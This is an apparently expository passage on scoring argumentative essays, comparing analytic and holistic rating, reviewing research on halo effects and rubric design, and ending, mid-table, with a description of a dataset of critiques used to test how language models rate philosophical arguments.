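The extra time that analytic scoring takes could be used for more holistic raters. Five holistic raters would need a total of seven and a half days, less than one analytic rater. By the Spearman-Brown formula, if one holistic rater has a reliability of .80, five have a combined reliability of .95, compared with .82 for the single analytic rater. Even two holistic raters, who would need three days in total, reach .89. If the only purpose is a reliable overall score, using several holistic raters seems a better use of time here than analytic scoring.

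In large examinations, the extra time that analytic scoring takes can make it infeasible. *Reliability of Reading of the College Board English Composition Test, December 1963* (Coffman, McConville and Myers, 1964) describes an examination in which 145 readers scored about 80,000 short essays in a week, at least 550 each. If analytic scoring had slowed them as much as it slowed Lin and Xiao's raters, scoring the essays in a week would have required more than 800 readers.

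Jeong, who designed a yes/no analytic scale for a university placement test, notes that scales of this type are easy to use and put less load on raters' working memory. Training can take more time than scoring. Schipolowski and Böhme's 80 hours of training per rater applied to both methods, so for a small batch of essays the choice of method would hardly have changed the total time.

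## How to detect and reduce halo effects

The extra work of analytic scoring is of little use if all the criterion scores reflect one general impression. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike described this problem in 1920, in ratings of people rather than essays. When raters judged the same man's intelligence, industry, technical skill and reliability, their ratings were "very highly correlated and very evenly correlated". Thorndike concluded that raters thought of a man as generally good or generally inferior and let that feeling influence each separate rating, an effect he called a halo.

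*Procedures in employment psychology* (Bingham and Freyd, 1926) gives some of his army figures. One judge's ratings of 137 aviation cadets for intelligence correlated at .64 with his ratings for character, .58 with leadership and .51 with physique. Eight judges also rated the cadets' flying ability, and these ratings correlated at .67 on average with their ratings of general ability as an officer. It is hard to see why intelligence should be almost as closely related to physique as to leadership, which it may well help.

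### True and illusory halo

Some qualities of writing tend to go together. A student who reads a lot may have both a wide vocabulary and a good sense of how to order an argument, and an accurate rater will then give her high scores for both. *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment* (Eckes and Jin, 2022) calls this true halo. Illusory halo comes from the rater. If the insult to car owners in the bus essay annoys a rater so much that she lowers its organization score from 5 to 3, her scores become more alike even though the essay's organization deserved a 5.

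Eckes and Jin describe three ways a halo effect can arise. The rater's general impression may set every score. One striking feature, such as neat handwriting, may dominate. Or the rater may not understand how the criteria differ, perhaps because she is tired or doesn't know the rubric well.

A high correlation between criteria is not enough to distinguish true halo from illusory halo. The table shows three situations in which raters score essays for reasons and for organization. In all three, the real quality of each has a variance of 1, and each score has a total variance of 1.6.

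| | The qualities go together | Each rater has a private halo | All raters share a halo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the real qualities | .80 | .40 | .40 |
| Variance from general impression | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Variance from separate errors | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Correlations between scores** | | | |
| One rater, both criteria | .50 | .50 | .50 |
| Two raters, same criterion | .63 | .63 | .88 |
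| Two raters, different criteria | .50 | .25 | .50 |

One rater's two scores correlate at .50 in all three columns. In the left column, this is .8/1.6 and comes entirely from a real relationship between the criteria. In the other two, it is (.4 + .4)/1.6, so half of it comes from the rater's impression. The correlation alone therefore can't show how much halo is present. Another common check, how little an essay's scores vary across criteria, has the same weakness.

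The bottom row is more useful. If one rater scores reasons and another scores organization, a halo that only one rater has can't carry over from one score to the other, and the correlation drops to .25. An organizer can make this comparison with any batch of essays that two people have scored on all the criteria. But the comparison misses a halo that all the raters share, which looks the same as true halo in the bottom row. A shared halo also makes the raters agree more on each criterion, here .88 instead of .63.

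### Splitting the criteria among raters

Lai, Wolfe and Vickers (2012) made this comparison in *Halo Effects and Analytic Scoring*, a study for the testing company Pearson. The study used 2,000 explanatory essays by seventh-graders and six groups of 40 raters. Four groups scored one criterion each: development of ideas, organization, voice, or conventions (spelling, punctuation, capitalization and grammar). A fifth group scored all four criteria, and a sixth gave a single holistic score. The scales ran from 0 to 3.

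All the groups trained on the same essays, and every rater had to match expert scores at least 80% of the time on two of three test sets. For each essay, Lai and colleagues picked two raters at random from each group and added the two raters' scores. The last column of the table gives their estimate of how closely the qualities would correlate without rater error, based on the groups that scored only one quality.

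| Pair of criteria | Different raters for each criterion | Same raters for all four | Estimate without rater error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development and organization | .56 | .73 | .82 |
| Development and voice | .59 | .71 | .87 |
| Development and conventions | .42 | .55 | .62 |
| Organization and voice | .63 | .75 | .99 |
| Organization and conventions | .52 | .65 | .83 |
| Voice and conventions | .50 | .62 | .81 |

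Every pair of criteria correlated more closely, by .12 to .17, when the same people scored both. In the group that scored everything, organization scores correlated more closely with the group's own voice scores (.75) than with the specialist group's organization scores (.65).

Most of the correlation still remained after the split, and the raw figures understate it because random disagreement between raters lowers correlations. The scores of two raters who scored only development correlated at .50, as did those of two who scored only organization. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the sum of two raters' scores therefore had a reliability of about .67. Dividing the observed correlation of .56 by .67 to correct for this disagreement gives .84, close to the .82 that Lai and colleagues got from a fuller model. In that model, organization and voice were almost indistinguishable.

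Lai and colleagues compared models with one to five underlying factors and concluded that at best two could be told apart, conventions and everything else. Even those correlated at .85. The statistical tests did not settle the number, since one measure of fit favored four factors, while one or two were adequate by another. Lai and colleagues chose two because the other factors overlapped too much to be useful.

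The overlap that remained may not all be true halo. In another model, Lai and colleagues separated what was specific to each criterion from what was common to all of a group's scores. Among raters who scored everything, the common part had four to six times the variance of any single criterion. To the researchers' surprise, the specialists' scores also had a common part, about twice as large as any single criterion, and the two common parts correlated at .91. This correlation could reflect real differences in general writing quality or a bias that nearly all the raters shared, such as a liking for long essays, and the study's design offers no way to tell which.

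The study has other limits. Lai and colleagues did not assign raters to groups at random, and 85% of the raters who scored development were under 60, compared with 40% of those who scored everything. The essays were also expository rather than argumentative.

### Features of the essay that cause halo

A researcher can show that a halo is illusory by changing one feature of an essay and leaving the rest alone. *Don't Just Judge the Spelling!* (Jansen, Vögelin et al., 2021) did this with four argumentative essays by secondary-school learners of English, on whether technology is making people lose their independence. Two essays were strong and two were weak. Each had one version with about one spelling or punctuation error per 100 words and another with seven. Fifty-one trainee teachers each scored all four essays, two with few errors and two with many.

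The extra errors lowered the spelling and punctuation score by 1.40 points on a four-level scale, as they should. They also lowered the scores for grammar (by .58), vocabulary (.43), the organization of paragraphs (.32), task completion (.29) and support of arguments (.20). The score for the introduction and conclusion fell by .17, which could have been due to chance. Some of these drops are defensible, because a missing full stop can look like a grammatical error and a misspelled word like a poor choice of word. But the arguments and their support were the same in both versions, so the score for support should not have fallen.

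Planting errors gives clear evidence of cause, but only for a handful of essays and one feature at a time. Trüb, Lohmann and colleagues (2026), in *Pursuing fair writing assessment*, used unaltered texts instead. They had 200 Swiss trainee teachers each score four of 34 picture stories, written by sixth-graders learning English, on nine criteria. The researchers then predicted the trainees' scores on each criterion from two trained experts' scores on all nine. Ideally, only the experts' score for that same criterion would help. If the experts' spelling score also helps to predict the trainees' score for level of detail, spelling has probably influenced how the trainees judged detail.

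Vocabulary and spelling each influenced seven of the other eight criteria. The trainees' scores for grammatical correctness are the most worrying, because the trainees seem to have judged grammar largely by other things. Their grammar scores correlated at .50 with the experts', but once the other eight criteria were included in the calculation, the experts' grammar score no longer had a clear effect, while spelling, vocabulary, cohesion and punctuation did.

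The method assumes the experts' scores are correct, but they contain some error too. When a predictor is noisy, the calculation credits part of its effect to related predictors, so some of the apparent halo may be a statistical artifact. The trainees were also beginners, and about three-quarters had never assessed an English text. All of them had scored the stories holistically first, which could have fixed a general impression in their minds.

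Content can also cause halo effects. In a 2025 study by Lohmann, Lötscher and others, cited by Trüb and colleagues, the language quality of argumentative essays affected their scores for structure and content, and content quality affected their scores for language and structure. A rater who admires an essay's argument may therefore score its language too high.

### Features of the rubric that cause halo

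Most rubrics are grids, with the same number of levels for every criterion. Humphry and Heldsinger (2014), in *Common Structural Design Features of Rubrics May Represent a Threat to Validity*, argue that this layout makes a pupil's scores on different criteria artificially alike. In the Western Australian test they studied, about 200 raters scored some 87,000 pupils' stories a year on nine criteria, most of them from 0 to 7. The total scores peaked near 9, 18 and 27, the totals for straight 1s, 2s and 3s. About 55% of the pupils got the same score on at least seven of the nine criteria. The pupils' reading and mathematics scores had no such peaks.

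Humphry and Heldsinger first suspected that raters' general impressions were causing the apparent halo, since one of the nine scores was an overall judgment. They had 27 raters score 632 stories, with each rater scoring only one criterion, but the apparent halo remained. They then found that the level descriptions overlapped. At level 2, one criterion required a beginning and a complication, and another required two or more connected ideas, which a story with a beginning and a complication almost always has. Dividing such criteria among raters can't help much, because the raters are still judging nearly the same thing. Rewording the descriptions reduced the pattern only modestly.

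Finally, the test's developers rebuilt the rubric from about 100 sample stories, describing as many levels for each criterion as they could tell apart, such as three for paragraphing and seven for vocabulary. The three peaks had appeared five years in a row with the old rubric, but there was a single smooth hump in the three years after the change.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the developers also replaced several criteria and because the peaks could disappear without any reduction in halo. A rater might form one general impression and give every criterion the matching level. On a grid, a slightly better impression can then raise all nine scores at once, so the total jumps by nine. If the criteria have different numbers of levels, their scores rise at different points and the total climbs in small steps, even though the rater is still making only one judgment. The new totals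 did correlate at .92 with a comparative judgement of the same texts, but that supports the total rather than the separate scores.

The order of the criteria may have a small influence on halo effects. In a 2015 eye-tracking study, Winke and Lim found that raters looked longest at the leftmost criterion on the rubric and least at the rightmost. In a later experiment, eleven newly trained Korean raters scored 30 argumentative essays about smoking in restaurants. They saw content, organization, vocabulary and language use one at a time, in that order, in reverse or in random order, and could not go back. The raters distinguished the criteria somewhat better in random order. In both fixed orders, content came next to organization and vocabulary next to language use, so judging one criterion could easily influence the score for a similar one.

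The experiment measured halo indirectly, by testing whether raters were reliably stricter on some criteria than on others. The reasoning was that raters who can't tell criteria apart will score them all equally strictly. The criteria differed by at most half a point on a seven-point scale in any of the three orders, and two of the raters showed signs of halo in all three.

### Whether holistic scoring avoids the bias

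Defenders of analytic scoring can object that holistic scores have the same biases but hide them, and this is largely right. Lee, Gentile and Kantor (2008), in *Analytic Scoring of TOEFL® CBT Essays*, studied 930 essays on two topics from the computer-based TOEFL, an English test for university applicants. The essays had a holistic score and scores on six criteria. Length in words correlated more strongly with the holistic score (.89 on one topic and .90 on the other) than with any criterion score. Its correlation with development was .88 on both topics, and its correlations with mechanics were .60 and .67.

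Lee and colleagues then calculated partial correlations, which estimate how closely two scores would correlate among essays of the same length. The correlation between development and organization fell from .84 to .39 on the first topic and from .81 to .25 on the second. The correlation between development and the holistic score fell from .88 to .35 on both topics. Much of the apparent agreement between the scores was therefore associated with essay length.

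The raters were not necessarily rewarding length for its own sake. Better writers may write more in a timed test, and developing a point takes words. In that case, removing the effect of length also removes some real differences in quality. The raters also had instructions to give essays under about 90 words the lowest score on every criterion, which tied all six scores to length at the bottom of the scale.

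The planted errors allow a more direct comparison, because the trainee teachers in Jansen and colleagues' study also gave a holistic score. The errors lowered that score by .67 on a six-level scale, or 13% of the distance from bottom to top. They lowered the equally weighted sum of the seven analytic scores by 3.39 out of a possible 21 points, or 16%, so the analytic total was no better protected than the holistic score. The spelling and punctuation score accounted for 1.40 points of that drop, and the other 1.99 came from the six criteria that were supposed to ignore spelling. A designer who meant spelling and punctuation to count for a seventh of the total would have penalized these errors more than twice as heavily as intended.

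Analytic scoring makes halo effects easier to find and correct. Spelling is a legitimate part of overall quality, so unless the rubric states a weight, nobody can say how far a holistic score should fall for seven spelling errors per 100 words. But a score for support of arguments should not fall at all for misspellings. If it does, the organizers can retrain the raters or have someone else score that criterion.

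Separate scores can also mislead students in a way that a holistic score can't. A student who gets a low mark for argument because of her spelling will try to fix her argument instead of her spelling. Halo is less serious if the scores are used only to rank essays. A 1989 meta-analysis by Murphy and Balzer found that the amount of halo in ratings had little relation to their accuracy.

### Estimating halo for each rater

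Organizers who can't run experiments can look for halo in the scores they already have. Eckes and Jin tested a statistical model for this, which Jin and Chiu had published the same year. It starts from a common model of scoring, in which the odds of a rater giving one score rather than the score just below it depend on four things:

log(odds) = writer's ability − criterion's difficulty − difficulty of that step on the scale − rater's severity

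The new model sorts raters into two classes. For normal raters, each criterion has its own difficulty. For halo raters, all the criteria share one difficulty and one set of steps, as if they were a single criterion. The model then estimates the probability that each rater belongs to the halo class.

In one of Eckes and Jin's two datasets, the hardest of nine criteria was the description of a chart (difficulty 0.92) and the easiest was structure (−0.87). If the writer's ability, the rater's severity and the step on the scale exactly cancel out, a normal rater choosing between two neighboring scores for an essay would give the higher one 70% of the time for structure but only 28% for description. A halo rater would give the higher score half the time for both criteria, a difference that becomes visible over enough essays.

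The essays came from a German test for foreign university applicants, who have to describe data and then argue about a related question. The model put three of the twelve raters in this set in the halo class, each with a probability of at least .95. It did not clearly put any of the 18 raters in the other set, who scored only three criteria, in that class. Allowing for halo changed writers' ranks by about one place on average and seven at most. The new model did not fit the scores better than the ordinary one in either set.

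Jin and Chiu classified more than 99% of raters correctly in simulated data, but real data suit the model less well. It needs criteria that differ clearly in difficulty, and it works better with more essays per rater than the 30 or so available here. Eckes and Jin suggest examining the three raters' scores closely and using the findings in training. That seems sensible, since the evidence is too weak to justify dismissing any of them.

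The model also gives each writer a single ability, so even with more data it can't show whether a rater noticed that a student organizes well but argues badly. A rater who scored each essay from one general impression, but was always half a point stricter on description, could appear normal. If every rater had the same halo, the criteria would appear equally difficult.

### Remedies and their costs

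**Assigning each rater one criterion** is the most expensive remedy, because an essay scored on five criteria needs five raters. In Lai and colleagues' study, it lowered the correlations between criteria by .12 to .17 and slightly improved rater agreement on each criterion. It did not remove the pattern in Western Australia, where the descriptions of the criteria overlapped.

A rater assigned one criterion can still notice things outside it. Jansen and colleagues describe experiments from the 1960s in which Scannell and Marshall asked people to grade a history essay on its content alone, and copies with many errors still got lower marks. If spelling is the concern, correcting it in the copies given to raters scoring the argument may be more effective. Organizers with two raters per essay could also give one the argument criteria and the other the language criteria. This costs no more than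 having both score everything, but each criterion then gets only one score.

**One criterion per pass** means that a rater scores the whole batch on one criterion, such as reasons, then shuffles it and scores it again on another, such as organization. This takes about as much reading as the first remedy but needs fewer people. To prepare its essays, the Korean experiment had four expert raters use this method, with at least a week between passes and a different order of criteria for each rater. Only three of the 30 essays had nearly equal scores across criteria, but this doesn't show that the method reduces halo, because the researcher had deliberately picked essays with uneven scores. A quicker variant is to score each essay once with the criteria in random order, which had the small benefit described above.

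**Varying the number of levels** between criteria requires work on the rubric but no extra work on each essay. The designer reads a good sample of essays and describes only the differences she can see. For essays like the one about buses, the reply to objections might need three levels (ignores them, mentions one, answers one), while language might need six. This removes levels that raters can't tell apart and would otherwise choose between based on their general impression. In Western Australia, it ended the clustering of total scores, but it is still unclear whether it makes the separate scores more accurate.

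**Warnings** cost almost nothing. In a second experiment with the same essays, Jansen and colleagues told 30 trainee teachers that studies show spelling errors strongly influence teachers' judgments of text quality. Another 36 were told only to judge in a balanced and fair way. The table shows how far the extra errors lowered each score. (Two pairs of columns in the published table of averages seem to have been swapped. These figures correct for that, and they fit the published tests.)

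| Criterion | Told to be fair | Warned about spelling |
|---|---|---|
| Support of arguments | .61 | .07 |
| Vocabulary | .69 | .40 |
| Task completion | .52 | .25 |
| Introduction and conclusion | .50 | .20 |
| Organization of paragraphs | .48 | .45 |
| Grammar | .85 | .72 |

Jansen and colleagues count the improvements in the top three rows as significant, but they used one-sided tests, which check only whether the warning helped. Under the usual two-sided tests, only the improvement in support of arguments would be significant. That improvement may also be overstated, since unwarned trainees in the first experiment had lowered that score by only .20. Still, a single sentence on the screen nearly eliminated the effect of spelling on the score that matters most for an argument, while the general appeal to fairness left large effects on every criterion. A warning should therefore name the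 specific bias. The experiment did not test whether the warning's effect lasts beyond four essays.

**Using fewer criteria** saves money. It doesn't make raters less prone to halo, but it stops organizers from reporting distinctions that raters aren't making. Lai and colleagues' results would justify two scores, one for conventions and one for everything else. Lee and colleagues also found that mechanics was the most distinct of their six criteria. Only 13% of their essays on one topic and 11% on the other had clearly uneven scores.

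But separate scores are most useful for those uneven essays, and neither study had a criterion for how well a writer answers objections. A student can write a well-organized essay that insults her opponents instead of answering them. Before merging two criteria, a designer should have different raters score each one on a sample that includes essays like that.

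## What an overall score and criterion scores each leave out

Raters can agree closely, keep every criterion separate, and still produce misleading scores. According to Haswell and Elliot, Wiseman, the English chief examiner, thought that a validity study of Devon's essay marks had to follow the pupils into grammar school and see how they did there. Most essay scores have no later result to check them against. If a teacher gives the bus essay a 4, nothing that happens next year will show that it deserved a 3. Arguments about validity are therefore mostly about what a score leaves out and how much that matters for the decision being made.

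### The hidden weights in an overall score

Suppose Anna and Ben also write about free buses. Anna has strong reasons and a good answer to the cost objection, but her prose is hard to follow. Ben writes beautifully but offers little argument. The table shows the overall scores they might get from three holistic raters who notice the same strengths and weaknesses but weigh them differently.

| | Argument | Language | Rater who weighs both equally | Rater who counts argument triple | Rater who counts language triple |
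|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 6 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Ben | 2 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

Averaging the scores in the last two columns gives each student a 4. With enough raters of each kind, that average would be very reliable, but it would still be a compromise between people who disagree about what makes an essay good.

The weights can also change from one essay to the next. Carr (2000), in *A Comparison of the Effects of Analytic and Holistic Rating Scale Types*, cites a study by Vaughan in which language problems made up a third of holistic raters' negative comments on one student's essay and all of them on another's. The second essay may have had no other faults, but nobody could tell that from its score. The weights may also differ between groups of writers, so the same score may mostly reflect content and organization in one group and language in another. Huot concluded in a 1990 review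 that content and organization influence holistic raters most. But Homburg accounted for 84% of the variance in intermediate English learners' holistic scores with five measures of their language, such as error rates and words per sentence.

How much this matters depends on how many students resemble Anna or Ben. Few of the TOEFL essays that Lee and colleagues studied had clearly uneven scores. But Carr also cites Kroll's study of 100 essays by advanced learners, in which ratings of organization and coherence had almost no correlation (.083) with grammatical accuracy. At that correlation, nearly half of the essays would rank in the top half on one quality and the bottom half on the other. A halo effect may explain some of the difference between the two studies, since the same raters scored all the criteria for the TOEFL essays.

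Anna and Ben also need opposite advice, and neither can tell from a 4 what to improve. A holistic rater can write comments, but then the advice comes from the comments rather than the score.

### How a new scale changed a whole test

Carr studied a UCLA placement test for non-native speakers, which had listening, reading and essay sections. Raters originally scored the essays for content, organization and language, with language counting double. In 1996 the university switched to a single score on a six-level scale. Carr compared the two methods on 83 essays from 1995 that teaching assistants had rescored on the new scale.

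The old and new essay scores correlated at only .497. Disagreement between raters lowered the correlation, but Carr's factor analysis implies that it would have been a little under .6 even without that disagreement. The students' total test scores correlated at .880, partly because both totals included the same listening and reading scores. Even at that correlation, about one student in six would fall on different sides of a cutoff in the middle of the ranking, depending on which scale the raters used.

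The meaning of the total had also changed, even though the listening and reading sections had stayed the same. With the old scale, reading did the most to determine students' totals, followed by listening and then the essay. With the new scale, the essay did the most, followed by reading and then listening.

The switch from three scores to one does not account for all of this. The new scale covered only language, including how well sentences and paragraphs connect, so a student lost no points for a poor argument. The new essay scores also varied more than the other scores, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points compared with 4.6 for reading and 4.1 for listening, and a smaller multiplier would have reduced their influence on the total. Carr's study is good evidence that a program can't change its scale and still treat the totals as equivalent, but it doesn't isolate the effect of switching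 to holistic scoring.

Carr points out that adding up criterion scores doesn't avoid the problem, because a middling total can mean average work throughout or a mixture of very good and very bad. Anna and Ben would both get 8 out of 12, and only someone who read their separate scores could tell them apart. When students at UCLA complained about their placement, staff mainly considered the language score, and this was one reason for dropping the other two.

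### Qualities that a list of criteria misses

Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, argues that criterion scores for work with no single right answer, such as essays and designs, would leave things out even if raters never made a mistake. He thinks that for many such works, error-free analytic and holistic grading would produce different grades, and the holistic grade would be closer to the truth.

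Sadler's first reason is that any list of criteria is a sample of the possible criteria. Rubrics for written work usually have between 6 and 12, but he once collected more than 50 from published lists, and he believes that some qualities can't be put into words at all. A student might argue that the debate about bus fares is beside the point, because cleaners travel at night and the buses stop at eleven. This may be the best idea in the class, but if the rubric covers only reasons, objections, organization and language, a rater who follows it strictly can't give the student credit for changing the question.

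Other qualities depend on how the parts fit together. Suppose a student says fares keep thousands of people off the buses, then answers the cost objection by saying free buses would attract hardly any extra passengers. Either point might earn a good score alone, but they contradict each other. A criterion for consistency would cover this case, if the designer thought to include one. But six criteria form 15 pairs and more than 40 larger groups, so no designer can plan for every combination.

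Some criteria also matter only if the essay meets another one. A student who hands in a well-organized, elegant history of the city's buses hasn't argued for anything. She might get 1 for reasons, 1 for replying to objections and 6 each for organization and language, an average of 3.5. Sadler says polish can't make up for failing to do the task, and that giving credit for it misleads the student. A different formula would fix this, so the objection applies more to plain averaging than to separate scores.

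Sadler proposes a demanding test for any list of criteria. The list fails if anyone can find or write an outstanding work that doesn't excel on every criterion, or produce a work that is strong on every criterion but not good. Probably no short rubric for essays would pass, but spending an afternoon looking for both kinds of counterexample to a new rubric seems an easy precaution.

Sadler reports that experienced teachers often notice that the total doesn't match their view of the essay, and that many then adjust the criterion scores until it does. The scores look to the student like an explanation of her grade, but the teacher chose them to fit it. Different teachers may also agree on the grade but disagree considerably about the criteria, which makes the criterion scores less useful to a student trying to learn from them. Sadler bases these observations on conversations with academics and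 gives no figures for how often these things happen.

The weak point in Sadler's argument is his assumption that the overall judgment is usually better. A rater charmed by Ben's prose might call his essay brilliant when the separate scores are more accurate. Sadler admits there is no independent way to establish the true grade. He also lists the well-known faults of holistic grading, such as marking a middling essay down because it follows several excellent ones, and claims an advantage only for holistic grading that is "properly done". When the two methods disagree, it is sensible to reread the essay, because the disagreement doesn't show which of them is wrong.

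### The study of 124 criteria

Teachers may not use every criterion that appears in published lists. In *Studying Rubric-Free Assessment at City University*, Broad (2003) tried to find out what they do use. City University is a pseudonym for a large American university where about fifty instructors decided in groups, without a rubric, which first-year students' writing should pass. Broad recorded their discussions and searched some 700 pages of transcripts and documents for every factor that an instructor said had influenced a decision, and his first list had 124 factors.

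Broad did not ask for a list of criteria, and the count of 124 does not mean that each teacher had that many in mind, although people sometimes cite it that way. He later merged many of the factors, and *Textual Criteria* (2003), the next chapter of the same book, gives a final count of 89. Of these, 46 concern the text itself, 22 concern its context, such as whether the student is ready for the next course, and 21 are other influences, such as comparisons with other students' work. The fairest number to compare with the number of criteria in a rubric is therefore 46, and even that includes titles and graphics.

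The discussion was also quite concentrated. Ten of the 46 textual criteria account for about 63% of the lines Broad coded for textual criteria, counting a line once for each criterion it concerns. A rubric with those ten criteria could have covered most of what these teachers said about the texts, but it would have missed more than a third. Broad cautions that the amount of talk about a criterion is not the same as its importance.

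The study is only indirect evidence about argumentative essays. Its assignments included portraits, accounts of a significant event, reviews, and one essay proposing a solution to a problem. Teachers' discussion of mechanics such as grammar and spelling took up 1,571 lines, while their discussion of persuasiveness took up only 90. After mechanics, the most discussed of the 46 textual criteria was one that few scoring rubrics include. Broad calls it significance, the sense that the writer had explored something and learned from it.

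### The case for stating criteria in advance

Unstated criteria are unfair to students, who can't aim for a quality nobody has told them about. They are also hard to check. If a teacher raises a grade for "insight", a student who got a lower one can't tell whether her essay lacked insight or merely disagreed with the teacher. Sadler himself sets out much of this case, arguing that criteria announced in advance let students shape their work to the task, hold everyone to the same standard and show how the grade was reached.

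Broad's findings also support this side, although he is a critic of rubrics. Besides the text, his instructors discussed attendance, lateness and compassion for the writer. They spent 725 lines on their ideas of who the writer was, almost as many as the 731 on significance. A grader who is free to notice an unexpected merit can also be swayed by such things. In other scoring programs, Broad saw raters discount whatever wasn't on the rubric and favor what was, even when it had little to do with the essay. He regards this as a loss, but it also keeps a teacher's sympathies out of the grade.

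Sadler replies that fairness requires students to understand the grounds for their grades, and that a fixed list of criteria is only one way to achieve this. Students could instead judge many examples of one another's work, explain their judgments and gradually learn to recognize the qualities their teachers look for. This might work well in a seminar but is much less practical for a public examination whose candidates never meet the raters.

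A compromise is to publish the criteria with a rule for exceptions. Sadler observes that such lists almost never have one. A rater could then change a score for an unlisted quality, but only if they wrote down the reason and a second rater accepted it. The student with the night buses would get credit, and anyone who thought it undeserved could read the reason.

### Criteria designed for arguments

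In *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017) assemble a detailed list of criteria for arguments from theories going back to Aristotle, rather than using a single line for "content". They divide argument quality into three broad criteria: cogency, which is about logic; effectiveness, which is about rhetoric; and reasonableness, which is about dialectic, meaning how well the argument helps people settle a disagreement. Each has narrower criteria under it. "Local" criteria apply to the premises of a single argument, and "global" ones to its place in the wider debate.

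Three annotators then scored 320 short posts from online debates from 1 to 3 on each of these criteria and on overall quality. The results below are for the 304 posts that all three considered arguments. Agreement is measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

| Criterion | What a good argument does | Agreement | Correlation with overall quality |
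|---|---|---|---|
| **Cogency** | Has acceptable, relevant and sufficient premises | .44 | .84 |
| Local acceptability | Uses premises that deserve belief | .46 | .66 |
| Local relevance | Uses premises that bear on the conclusion | .47 | .61 |
| Local sufficiency | Gives enough reason to draw the conclusion | .44 | .74 |
| **Effectiveness** | Persuades its audience | .45 | .81 |
| Credibility | Makes the author worth believing | .37 | .52 |
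| Emotional appeal | Makes the audience more open to the argument | .26 | .30 |
| Clarity | Uses plain, correct language and keeps to the issue | .35 | .45 |
| Appropriateness | Suits its style to the issue | .36 | .42 |
| Arrangement | Presents things in the right order | .39 | .59 |
| **Reasonableness** | Helps to resolve the issue acceptably | .50 | .86 |
| Global acceptability | Raises points the audience accepts as worth considering, in an acceptable way | .44 | .71 |
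| Global relevance | Helps people reach a conclusion | .42 | .70 |
| Global sufficiency | Answers the objections one can anticipate | .27 | .68 |
| **Overall quality** | | .51 | |

The agreement is modest, and these figures are on the high side because each is for the two of the three annotators who agreed most on that criterion. In an earlier trial with seven annotators and simpler guidelines, no alpha was above .22. Overall quality had the highest agreement by a small margin, but the annotators scored it along with fourteen criteria that may have influenced how they judged it. One post in favor of banning plastic water bottles got 3, 2 and 3 for overall quality but 3, 1 and 2 for effectiveness, a small example of Sadler's point that judges can agree more closely on overall quality than on individual criteria.

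Global sufficiency covers whether an argument replies to objections, the step that the bus essay gets wrong. It had the second-lowest agreement among annotators, largely because the posts contained so few replies to score. Most annotators gave 231 of the 304 posts the lowest score, and only one post got the highest. Schipolowski and Böhme had the same trouble with counterarguments in schoolchildren's essays. Yet global sufficiency correlated with overall quality at .68, compared with .45 for clarity. Dropping it because raters disagree would make a rubric more reliable but worse at measuring argument. It would be better to require students to answer an objection, so that raters have more replies to compare.

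Each annotator scored every criterion, so a halo effect could have raised all the correlations. Cogency and effectiveness correlated at .81, although theorists distinguish a sound argument from a persuasive one. The insult in the bus essay, for example, might appeal to bus riders without making the argument sounder. Perhaps the better-reasoned posts really were more persuasive, but Wachsmuth and colleagues had no audience to test this on, and their annotators may have judged persuasiveness by whether the argument persuaded them.

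Even this list doesn't seem to pass Sadler's test. "Running buses costs money, so if riders don't pay, someone else must" has a believable premise that is relevant and sufficient, so it would score well on all the logical criteria, but it is nearly worthless as an essay. The score for global relevance might reflect some of this weakness, but none of the criteria covers originality or depth, probably the omissions that would matter most to a philosophy teacher. The list was tried on short posts, so the same correlations may not hold for long essays.

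### Choosing a method by purpose

Bacha argues that the choice of scale should depend on what the scores are for. The Lebanese essays in that study came from a final examination that helped decide which students moved up, and Bacha concluded that the program would benefit from more analytic measures. This is good advice if teachers will use the separate scores, for instance to help a student whose grammar is weaker than her ideas. If staff use only the total, and only to decide who moves up, producing the separate scores is unnecessary work.

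The table gives a reasonable starting point for each purpose. The placement entry follows Carr, who favors holistic scoring when a program will use only one essay score.

| Purpose | Method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking essays, as for a prize | Several holistic ratings of each essay, or comparative judgement | Only the order matters, extra raters improve it cheaply, and raters can reward merits that nobody listed |
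| Pass or fail | A holistic score with described levels and anchor papers, plus a yes/no check for anything essential | Anchor papers keep the standard steady, and the check stops good prose from carrying an essay that never answers an objection |
| Placement in courses | Holistic if the courses differ only in level, analytic if they teach different skills | Anna and Ben belong in different courses only if the program offers them |
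| Feedback | Criterion scores with written comments | The scores show a student where to work, and the comments explain what to change and cover qualities outside the rubric |
| Research | Criterion scores, plus an overall score from different raters | Separate scores show which quality changed, and an independent overall score can reveal that the criteria miss something |

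## Combining criterion scores for philosophical arguments

Anyone who scores criteria separately but needs a single number has to choose a rule for combining them. A plain average can give a respectable score to an elegantly written essay that doesn't argue for any claim. The problem is worse in philosophy, where a clear and concise argument can still be completely wrong, and there is usually no agreed answer to check it against.

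*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes the LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) dataset as a test of how well language models judge arguments. Its first version, dated September 2025 and posted in July 2026, has 951 critiques of 442 positions on subjects such as ethics, politics, decision theory and AI safety. The positions range from one line to essays of many pages, and each critique tries to refute one position. Six raters produced 1,458 ratings, each with six criterion scores and an overall score, all from 0 to 1.

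### Why the team rates arguments and not conclusions

The team calls a question conceptual if nobody can realistically look up the answer and there is no accepted method for finding it, but people can still make progress by debating arguments. Whether God exists is one such question. If examiners graded essays on it by whether the conclusion was right, the grades would depend on the examiners' religious beliefs. But a believer and an atheist might well agree that a particular argument for God's existence assumes what it sets out to prove.

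The team's central claim is therefore that people can judge an individual argument, in context, far more reliably than they can judge a conclusion. The raters' discussions give this some support. In one case, raters who disagreed about whether a critique's conclusion was correct still largely agreed on how strong the critique was.

Raters can't entirely avoid judging conclusions. If a position rests openly on the claim that God exists and the critique simply denies it, the rater has to take a side. The same problem arises with intuition pumps, which are imagined cases meant to provoke a particular reaction, because people's reactions often match the conclusions they already hold. The team found that this caused much less disagreement than differences in interpretation did, but acknowledges that the result might have been different with other raters.

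### The six criteria

| Criterion | What the rater asks | A score of 1 means |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly would the position suffer if the claims under attack were false? | It would collapse |
| Strength | How far does the critique refute the claims it attacks? | It refutes them completely |
| Correctness | What share of the critique is true? | It has no false statements |
| Clarity | After some effort, can a reader pin down what the critique means? | It is reasonably precise |
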